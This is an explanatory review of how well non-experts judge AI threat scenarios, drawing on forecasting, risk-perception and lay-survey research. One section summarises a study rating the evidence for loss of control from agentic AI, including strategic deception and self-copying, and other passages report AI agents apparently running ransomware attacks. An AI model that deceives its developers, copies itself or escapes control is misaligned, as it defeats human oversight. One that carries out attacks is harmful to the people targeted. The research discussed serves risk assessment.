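# Whether non-experts can judge AI threat scenarios reliably

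## What it means to judge an AI threat scenario reliably

An AI threat scenario is an account of the steps by which an AI capability could lead to serious harm. It has an actor (a criminal group, a state, sometimes the AI system itself), a route and an outcome. Legislators and officials rely on these accounts when they write laws and set budgets, and voters see them in the news. Most of these readers are non-experts, meaning they have no training in AI or in the field where the harm would occur. Researchers have used "judging" a scenario to mean several different things, and how well non-experts do it depends on which meaning is used.

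### A ransomware scenario, step by step

In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money. In the AI version, a system such as a large language model does some or all of the work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models one such attack on a small firm as a chain of steps. The attackers find a weakness in an internet-facing system and obtain tools to exploit it. They get in, run their own code, gain administrator rights, locate the valuable data, spread to other machines, copy the data out and encrypt what remains. The attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack had ten steps, and each succeeded 80% of the time given that the earlier ones did, the whole attack would succeed only about 11% of the time.

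The model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of groups attempting such attacks, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. AI could raise any of these, and doubling two of them would quadruple the total.

Some of these inputs are guesses even before considering AI's effect. Murray and colleagues found little data on failed attacks, so they estimated a group's yearly attempts using three rough methods, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They advise against using their exact results for decisions.

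### What a reader can be asked to do

One task is to understand the mechanism, including why the attackers copy the data before encrypting it. A well-prepared victim can restore its files from backups, but the attackers can still pressure it by threatening to publish the stolen data. A reader who misses this will overrate backups as a defence.

Judging plausibility is a separate task of checking whether the scenario is internally consistent and fits what is known, including recent cases. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described an attack that it said an AI agent had planned and executed without human direction (Constantin 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). Investigators at Bitdefender, another security firm, concluded that in a September 2026 attack on a group of British schools, a person set the goals while a model did the mechanical work (Infosecurity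 Magazine, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*). They inferred this from timing, because complete rewrites of failed commands arrived as quickly as tiny corrections. Both accounts come from companies that sell security products, and the second rests on inference, but together they make it hard to call AI-assisted ransomware far-fetched.

Estimating how likely a threat is requires a defined event and a date, but numbers that look like probabilities often measure something else. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a security vendor's survey of victims. The 84% is the share of victims who said their attackers had used AI. It is not the chance that a given firm will be attacked, and it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much AI raises an attacker's success compared with the tools available otherwise. Victims may also know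 little about what their attackers used.

A reader might instead have to rank the scenario against other risks. This is easier than giving a probability because only the order matters, but harder because it requires a common measure for harms as different as ransomware losses and deaths in an epidemic. Finally, a reader can say what would change their mind. When two people disagree, a crux is a question whose answer would shift the view of one or both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Whether Sysdig's case counts against that judgement depends on what "advanced" means, which the two sides of an argument would have to settle beforehand.

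Skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to another. A security engineer can explain every step of an attack and still give poor probabilities, while a good forecaster may do well from the base rate (how often events of that kind have happened before) with little understanding of the mechanism. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats a coherent scenario as a precondition for robust numbers. That seems right for new kinds of harm, which have no base rate. For familiar kinds, a forecaster can sometimes estimate the probability without a scenario.

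### Who does the judging

Studies in this field compare four groups. The public usually means a survey sample. Policymakers are legislators, officials and the people who advise them. Domain experts, such as virologists or security engineers, have professional knowledge of a question's subject. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and they usually have no special knowledge of the subject.

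The groups overlap. A legislator may be a physician, and an AI researcher is a layperson about weapons unless they have studied them separately. The label "expert" also covers varied expertise, and few people are experts on every part of a scenario that crosses two or three fields. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, studied 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. The questions were about how language models would affect the risk of an epidemic, so answering them also required a view on AI progress, which neither specialism supplies.

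### Calibration, discrimination and consistency

Reliability in estimating probabilities has three parts. Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. They are consistent if they give the same answer when a question is reworded and their estimates follow the rules of probability. The conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, is a failure of consistency.

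Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 10 of 100 possible events will happen, someone who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which ten to worry about.

The usual measure of accuracy rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, use to compare people with language models:

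Brier score = (f − o)²

A forecast's score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.0625, so the 25% forecast does worse. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

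In the example of 100 events, the person who always says 10% averages 0.09. A second forecaster gives 40% to 20 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but averages 0.0675, and the difference is due entirely to discrimination.

Under this score, forecasters also have no reason to report a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is smallest when f equals p.

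### Why catastrophes resist scoring

For rare events, that first term is close to zero. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If two forecasters gave those two figures for the same risk, they would differ by a factor of five, which is a large disagreement for anyone setting a budget. Yet if the 0.3% forecast is right, the other forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144.

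Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose ten years go by without such an epidemic, and treat each year's risk as constant and separate from the others:

- On the first forecast, the chance of ten quiet years was (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.970.
- On the second, it was (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 0.860.
- The ratio is 0.970 / 0.860 ≈ 1.13.

So a decade without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.13. Someone who started with equal credence in the two forecasters would end the decade at roughly 53 to 47. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 190 such years. An epidemic in any one year would shift the odds by a factor of five toward the higher estimate.

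Rarity is less of an obstacle when there are many comparable cases. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can check a 0.3% estimate quite well. There is no such pool of AI catastrophes, and a constant yearly risk is doubtful because the technology changes from year to year. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran a tournament on threats to humanity, acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that there are limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

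### Three substitutes for a known outcome

Researchers who can't wait for a catastrophe score something else.

The first substitute is the near-term question, such as how AI systems will do on a mathematics test in two years. There are many such questions and they resolve quickly, but it is hard to infer from them how well someone judges long-run risk. In the tournament reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the scores gave little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust. A forecaster can also score well on near-term questions by always predicting no change, a rule that would miss any first catastrophe. That rule did well in the tournament, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen.

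A second approach is to run an experiment and ask people to predict its result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial that Active Site ran to test whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Such a trial is closer to the mechanism of a threat scenario than a benchmark score is, and it gives a definite answer. But it tests only one step in the scenario, with the models available at the time. The forecasters thought that if a future repeat showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. That estimate of the effect outside the laboratory is also a forecast, and nobody has scored it.

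The third substitute is agreement with experts. A researcher scores everyone else by how close their answers are to the specialists'. This works for settled facts, such as what a stolen administrator's password allows. For forecasts, it assumes that the experts are right, which is what needs testing. Most participants in the biosecurity study expected AI to match the top virology team on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A layperson who had predicted "this year" would have been right but scored badly. Specialists also don't always provide a single answer to score against. The nine security experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted differed widely in how confident they were in their own estimates.

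### Plausibility as a separate criterion

Where neither outcomes nor good substitutes exist, a reader can still assess how strong the evidence for a scenario is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for doing this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. They define plausibility as the quality and direction of the evidence, and state that it is not a probability. A claim is "highly plausible" if there is good evidence for it and "highly implausible" if there is good evidence against it. Weaker evidence makes a claim "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and very poor evidence in either direction makes it "speculative".

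Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that published threat models associate with loss of control, including strategic deception and self-copying. Three raters assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Six properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-copying was rated speculative because two studies had conflicting results, and situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. Loss of control was rated "weakly plausible" overall.

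In ordinary English that phrase sounds like "probably not", and a legislator could easily read it that way. It means that the experiments lean towards the risk but have serious flaws, mostly because they took place in artificial settings. Plausibility in this sense measures the strength of the evidence, which can differ completely from how probable an event is. A large asteroid striking the Earth next year is highly plausible by this standard, because we can inspect the craters of earlier impacts, but it is extremely improbable. A new AI capability may have only poor evidence behind it and still be quite likely to arrive. The verdict is also tied to a date, since the studies cover systems available up to mid-2025.

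The ratings depend a good deal on the rater. When Uuk and colleagues worked out how a stricter judge would have scored the same studies, five of the six weakly plausible properties dropped to speculative, and only strategic deception kept its rating. A more generous judge would have raised deception and agency (the capacity to plan and act autonomously) to highly plausible, and would have reversed the finding on situational awareness. The raters were also not wholly independent, because they could see the same AI-generated critiques of the studies. Publishing the rules lets other people rescore the evidence and find where they differ, but showing that the rules are right would take an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that none exists.

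## Laboratory studies of how people judge scenarios and risks

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used inconsistent estimates, such as those in the conjunction fallacy, to find errors in judgement without waiting for outcomes. Inconsistent estimates cannot all be right, even when nobody knows the true probability of an event. The results are relevant to AI threat scenarios because these are detailed stories about uncertain events.

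### How detail raises a story's apparent probability

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few large answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination.

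The invasion gives the suspension a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. A motive can have the same effect. In one problem, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible police conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability.

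Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment can't rule out that those who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that hadn't occurred to the others, and sensibly raised their estimates. In that case the 0.14% estimate was too low, because the people who were asked about the diplomatic break alone had failed to imagine that route.

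Other tests put both versions in front of the same person. The best known describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In a similar test, physicians made the same error despite their training. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% of those who saw both versions ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone. When the researchers showed another group of physicians that they had made this error, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

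Some psychologists reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings, so people may be answering a different question, such as which description fits Linda better. A gambling experiment in the 1983 paper avoids the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can appear only if the shorter one does. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, and it was chosen by 65% of those playing for real money and 62% of those only imagining the bet.

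Rewording the question reduced the error more than offering money did. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When they were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake, and the figure fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. Training in statistics also reduced the error when the two statements about Linda appeared together, though 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it. Counting cases is harder for an AI catastrophe, because a reader would have to imagine 100 possible futures instead of 100 men.

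### How listing the possibilities raises the total

Tversky later developed a broader explanation with Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" mean the same thing, but the longer version usually gets a higher estimate because it reminds people of accidents they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered more prominent.

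In the theory, each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out a description tends to raise its support. Suppose an illness has four possible outcomes, each with a support of 1 when considered by name. Someone who judges only the first outcome lumps the other three together as "anything else", which might have a support of 2 instead of 3. The first outcome then gets 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. If other people judge each of the remaining outcomes the same way, the four estimates add up to 133%. With only two outcomes, there is nothing to lump together, and the estimates add up to 100%.

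Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors' probability estimates for the possible outcomes of a case can total more than 100%. They gave 52 physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages totaled 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%.

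The two-outcome result counts against a simpler explanation, that people overrate whatever a researcher asks them about. If they did, both figures would have been too high. Tversky and Koehler also tested whether people treat the question as a hint. They asked participants to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. Participants had no reason to take that digit as a hint, but the percentages still added up to more than 100%.

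The effect can also change what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and the other half read a list that added four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. Similarly, a legislator who reads five examples of AI misuse might be more likely to fund a defence than one who reads a single example.

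Listing more possibilities doesn't always make an event seem more likely. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, identified conditions in which people's estimates for the parts add up to less than 100%. They attribute both this error and the opposite one, totals above 100%, to how people gather evidence for each possibility. In other experiments, people judged a category less likely when it was spelled out with examples that had little support. So a report that lists a dozen far-fetched routes to an AI disaster could leave its readers less worried than one that lists none.

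### A chain of steps and a set of routes

The errors pull in opposite directions, which is easiest to see by working out two sums. First, take a scenario with five steps, each of which has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Then take a kind of harm that could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so the chance that at least one does is:

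1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The chain has about a 17% chance of working, and the set of routes has about an 18% chance of leading to harm. The plan seems probable because each step will probably work, whereas the harm seems remote because each route to it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios therefore favour outcomes that depend on a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

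A vivid story can make people overestimate one threat while underestimating the total risk. If a detailed article describes criminals using an AI model to shut down a hospital's network, the detail makes that attack seem more likely than it is. Readers also give too little weight to the other ways AI could harm hospitals, which the article doesn't mention, so they may underestimate the total risk to hospitals.

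Redelmeier and colleagues found this effect in another of their cases, a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw a short list of two diagnoses and "none of the above" put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31% and of "none of the above" at 50%. Other doctors saw a longer list that also named three of the diseases covered by "none of the above". They put gastroenteritis at 16% and all the possibilities that the short list had lumped together at 69%. The researchers advise clinicians to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. People who read threat scenarios could also follow this advice, since asking for five other routes to the same harm takes little technical knowledge.

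People who calculate a scenario's probability still have to judge how likely each step is. A chain of five steps has a 33% chance of succeeding if each step has an 80% chance, and a 59% chance if each has a 90% chance. People can also underestimate the total by forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps worked. Criminals who have broken into a well-defended network have shown skill, so they are more likely than average to manage the next step.

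The weak point in the set of routes is the assumption that they are independent. The chance of harm is 2% if the same conditions cause all ten, so that they always happen together, but 20% if no two can happen together. A reader therefore needs to know how the routes are connected, which a list doesn't show.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Probability is only part of what people mean by risk. *Perception of risk* (1987), by Paul Slovic, reviews a decade of research on the subject. In one study, Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of a business club and a group of experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th.

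The lay groups' estimates of how many people nuclear power would kill in a normal year were among the lowest for any of the 30 items, so they had not simply overestimated the number of deaths. Nuclear power stood out because people saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. All four groups rated the hazards' qualities similarly, and their ratings put nuclear power at or near the extreme on each undesirable quality.

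Slovic's group found that the qualities people perceive in hazards fall into two clusters. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" covers hazards that seem new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread predicted lay opinion better, and the more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' risk rankings followed annual deaths much more closely than lay people's did.

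AI threat scenarios differ a good deal in how much dread they evoke and how unknown the risk seems. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would probably rate high on both, as would an epidemic started with a model's help. Fraud using cloned voices is more familiar and kills nobody, so Slovic's results imply that people would worry less about it per unit of harm. The results also suggest that a single accident could have effects far out of proportion to its death toll. Slovic's example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, had few if any direct victims but led to much tighter regulation, because people took it as a sign that experts didn't understand the technology.

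Dread can reflect things a government may reasonably care about, such as whether a harm can be stopped once it starts and whether its victims chose the risk, so it is not necessarily a bias. Annual deaths are also a poor measure of a danger that has not yet killed anyone. But it is a problem when readers use the strength of their dread as evidence of probability.

People also misjudge frequencies. When Slovic and his colleagues asked students and League of Women Voters members how often 41 causes of death occur, the participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated undramatic ones such as diabetes. The researchers attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Heavy news coverage of one kind of AI incident would probably lead people to overestimate how often it happens.

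### How different experts and laypeople are

The nuclear power result helped establish the idea that experts see risk accurately and the public does not. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for this idea. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the laypeople in social and demographic traits that correlate with how people judge risk. For example, if a sample of toxicologists is mostly male and a sample of the public is half female, a difference between their judgments may be due to sex rather than knowledge of toxicology.

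Very little of this research had tested accuracy. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe could name only one earlier study that had checked both experts' and laypeople's estimates of the size of risks against the facts. In that study, by Slovic's group, the experts' estimates of deaths were closer to the true numbers than the public's. But the study had only 15 experts, including a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. Although they assessed risks professionally, most had no special expertise in most of the hazards on the list.

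The nine studies are too flawed to establish either that laypeople judge risks as well as experts do or that one group is better. Any expert advantage therefore has to be demonstrated for each type of question, and that requires some idea of when an advantage is likely.

### When experts' judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues are reliably related to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

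Chess players and livestock judges meet both conditions, but stockbrokers who pick shares do not. An uncertain environment can still qualify, as poker does, because good players learn which hands tend to win. Confidence can't replace the conditions, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition they had no way to learn. Kahneman and Klein also observe that a professional may be skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others, without knowing which parts are which.

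AI threat scenarios usually combine steps on which experts get prompt feedback with steps on which they don't. Someone who tests companies' defences by trying to break in finds out within days whether an attack worked, and may do this dozens of times a year. A virologist sees whether a cell culture grows. Their judgement about those steps deserves considerable weight, although AI can make even that judgement less reliable. For example, an engineer's sense of how long it takes to write an attack tool comes from watching people do it, and will mislead once a model writes the tool.

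People have less chance to learn from experience about the other parts of a scenario. Defenders seldom learn how many criminal groups considered an attack and gave up, and Murray and colleagues found that there is little data on attacks that fail. AI researchers quickly learn whether a change in training raised a test score, but they get very little feedback on what people then do with the model. Nobody has had any practice judging the last step, from a successful attack to a catastrophe.

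People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Warnings about AI can have the reverse problem. If a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the defence may have worked or the threat may never have existed, so the person who gave the warning learns little.

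*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports Philip Tetlock's study of experts working without these conditions. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented professionally on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each possibility an equal chance, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. About 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened.

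Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Both groups easily beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so knowledge helped up to a point. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. People who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. If the same holds for AI, the witness who gives a committee the clearest and most confident story isn't the one to rely on for a probability. Tetlock's later tournaments identified superforecasters, who did much better on political questions but have often underestimated the pace of AI progress.

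Tetlock's result is narrower than is often assumed. He left out questions that experts would have found too easy, and those are the ones where specialists would have had the largest advantage over the public. A layperson might not know that a ransomware group can profit even when its victim has backups, and nothing in his data suggests that a specialist would be no more likely to know it. His findings apply to forecasts of complicated events months or years ahead, which resemble the later steps of most AI scenarios more than the early ones.

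### Applying these results to AI

Almost none of these experiments concerned AI, and most did not pay people for being accurate. The lack of payment may not matter much, since real stakes made no difference in the gamble with the die. It is harder to know how often the errors occur outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce mistakes, and they say that their results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such mistakes are. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem therefore can't be taken as the share of legislators who would misjudge a well-written account of an AI attack.

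Participants also worked alone, usually for a few minutes, on descriptions of a few sentences. Legislators can question witnesses, ask for a second opinion and return to a subject over several months. That might correct an error if someone points out the missing routes, or entrench it if every witness tells the same story. Real life is harder in one respect, because a person reading a threat scenario normally sees only the detailed version, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, without the bare event beside it to reveal the contradiction.

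Contradictions also don't show which estimate to correct. If one group of readers puts the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack at 2%, and another puts the chance of the same attack caused by a named criminal group at 5%, the two figures can't both be right. The story may have led the second group to overestimate the risk, or the first group may have overlooked a real danger. A base rate could settle the question for floods or heart attacks, but a new kind of AI attack has none, so these experiments can't establish whether readers worry too much or too little.

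## Studies of laypeople reading AI risk scenarios

A small number of recent studies have shown AI scenarios to people without technical training. Some test comprehension, others measure how worried people are, and a few measure how likely people think the harm is.

### Twenty-four scenarios about an invented chatbot

The most detailed test of comprehension covers everyday failures rather than catastrophes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about Waso, a chatbot they invented so that people's opinions of real products wouldn't affect their answers. The scenarios cover 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways in which an AI system, its developers or its users cause harm. Many of them come from public databases of AI incidents, and others from stories people had told the researchers.

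Each scenario has two parts, a situation and a failure. In one scenario, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for nut-free recipes. Waso then suggests a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, and doesn't warn you. Some participants read only the first part and described something that could go wrong. The rest read both parts and rated how likely something similar was to happen in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

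To check which failure each scenario showed, Li and colleagues recruited eight people who had studied or published on responsible AI, a field concerned with the social harms of AI systems. Five were PhD students, two were master's students and one was an assistant professor. Each reviewed 12 of the 24 scenarios, so four people saw each one. For each scenario, reviewers first picked the failure modes that might explain the outcome, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed with it. At least three of the four agreed on 21 scenarios, which the researchers counted as validated.

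This is a lenient test, since accepting an explanation is easier than coming up with one. In six scenarios, at least three of the four reviewers initially picked a failure that the researchers had not intended, although each could pick several. For example, one scenario has Waso reproduce long passages from a paywalled news article. The researchers had written this as a case of unhelpful output, but they reclassified it as improper data collection because the reviewers saw it that way. If trained people differ this much over a two-sentence story, a layperson's unexpected answer isn't necessarily wrong.

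### What readers noticed and missed

The researchers recruited the 960 participants, all American adults, in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 93% already used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a survey from the same year. About 29% had a degree or work experience in computing. The results therefore come from people who know these tools better than most of the public, and probably better than many legislators.

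Participants were good at spotting failures they could see on the screen. Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Very few mentioned malicious use, the way developers collect data, or developers' failure to make clear what a system can and can't do. People who didn't use generative AI brought up data collection more often than users did, and some gave it as a reason for not using the technology.

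Li and colleagues conclude that people can be competent users of AI while knowing little about how companies build and release it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked participants only for "something" that could go wrong. A person who answers "it might make up a law" may also know that criminals use chatbots. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have discouraged people from thinking about users who intend harm. Researchers would have to ask about a failure directly to show that people don't know about it.

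Malicious use is the most important omission for threat scenarios, because readers who think only of an AI system's mistakes won't consider what an attacker could do with a system that works well.

Readers did better at naming consequences. For each scenario, the researchers recorded a harm that the original incident had caused or that they considered reasonably likely. In 19 of the 24 scenarios, at least a fifth of the people who read the full version named that harm. A fifth is a low threshold, since only about 20 people read each version, but some results were much stronger. For example, 17 readers of the nut allergy scenario named bodily injury. The harms people named depended heavily on the setting. In another scenario with the same failure of common sense, Waso claims that no African country's name starts with K, and readers worried about spreading a false belief at a trivia night.

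### Ratings of likelihood

Participants thought most of the failures were likely. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write essays they were supposed to write themselves called it "very likely". Only one person said the same of Waso answering a request for a summary with gibberish.

These ratings broadly match reported incidents. People rated misuse by users, the most common type of failure in the incident reports, as more likely than other failures. They rated physical harm, the rarest type of harm in the reports, as less likely than other harms. This might mean people can tell common problems from rare ones. But incident databases draw on published reports, and participants probably learned about AI failures from the news as well, so the ratings and the databases may match only because both reflect what journalists cover.

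The ratings can't be checked for calibration. "Very likely" had no defined probability, and participants rated whether the scenario "or something similar" would happen in the real world, without being told how often or by when. Many of the scenarios had already happened to someone, so "very likely" was a correct answer even for a failure that affects one user in a million.

The wording may also have raised the ratings. Tolsdorf and colleagues, who surveyed people about chatbot risks in 2025 without using scenarios, found that participants considered most of the risks unlikely. Li and colleagues found the opposite and suggest that stories make risks easier to relate to. Support theory would also predict higher ratings for stories. The two surveys differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would randomly assign people to read either a story or a bare description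 of the same risk.

### Workers rating scenarios about their own jobs

People without AI expertise may still know a lot about the place where it will be used. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), based on descriptions of 2,078 real job tasks. They asked 45 workers in ten occupations to rate ten scenarios each about their own line of work. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 4.03 for plausibility and 3.94 for fit with the task.

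A second language model, acting as a judge, gave the scenarios an average plausibility rating of 4.81. The two averages are not directly comparable because the AI judge rated all 8,356 scenarios, while the workers' 450 ratings covered only about 100 of them, since workers in the same occupation rated the same ten.

The workers' high average rating of 4.03 could reflect sound judgement or a readiness to agree. La Malfa and colleagues had instructed the model to tie each scenario to a real task, and they limited the number of scenarios per task to avoid far-fetched ones, so most were probably plausible. Testing whether the workers could recognise implausible scenarios would require mixing in decoys that a knowledgeable person should reject, such as an agent altering records it cannot reach. If workers gave the sound scenarios 4.0 and the decoys 1.5, their ratings would be informative, but if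 they gave the decoys 3.9, they would be approving whatever they read. The researchers don't describe any decoys.

The same problem affects the check on the AI judge. When a third model re-rated 370 of the scenarios, the two models rarely gave identical scores, but they put plausibility in the same broad band (negative, neutral or positive) 98.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because an average of 4.81 leaves room for very few scenarios outside the positive band, and two models that rated every scenario positive would always agree.

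The workers and the AI judge disagreed most about novelty. Workers rated the scenarios 2.96 for originality, while the judge rated them 1.80. For rarity, the ratings were 3.00 and 1.28. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that similar patterns appeared in the judge's training data. If so, its plausibility ratings may partly measure how familiar a text sounds, and would then add little independent support for the scenarios.

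### Whether knowing the setting can replace knowing the technology

Knowing the setting does seem to help people judge consequences. In a separate test by La Malfa and colleagues, 26 workers sorted scenarios using three lists of risk categories. One participant, a family doctor, preferred the list that named the danger to patients from a wrong prescription. The other lists led her to data privacy or a technical failure, which she thought missed the point. An AI engineer might not have seen why the wrong prescription mattered more than the faulty output that led to it.

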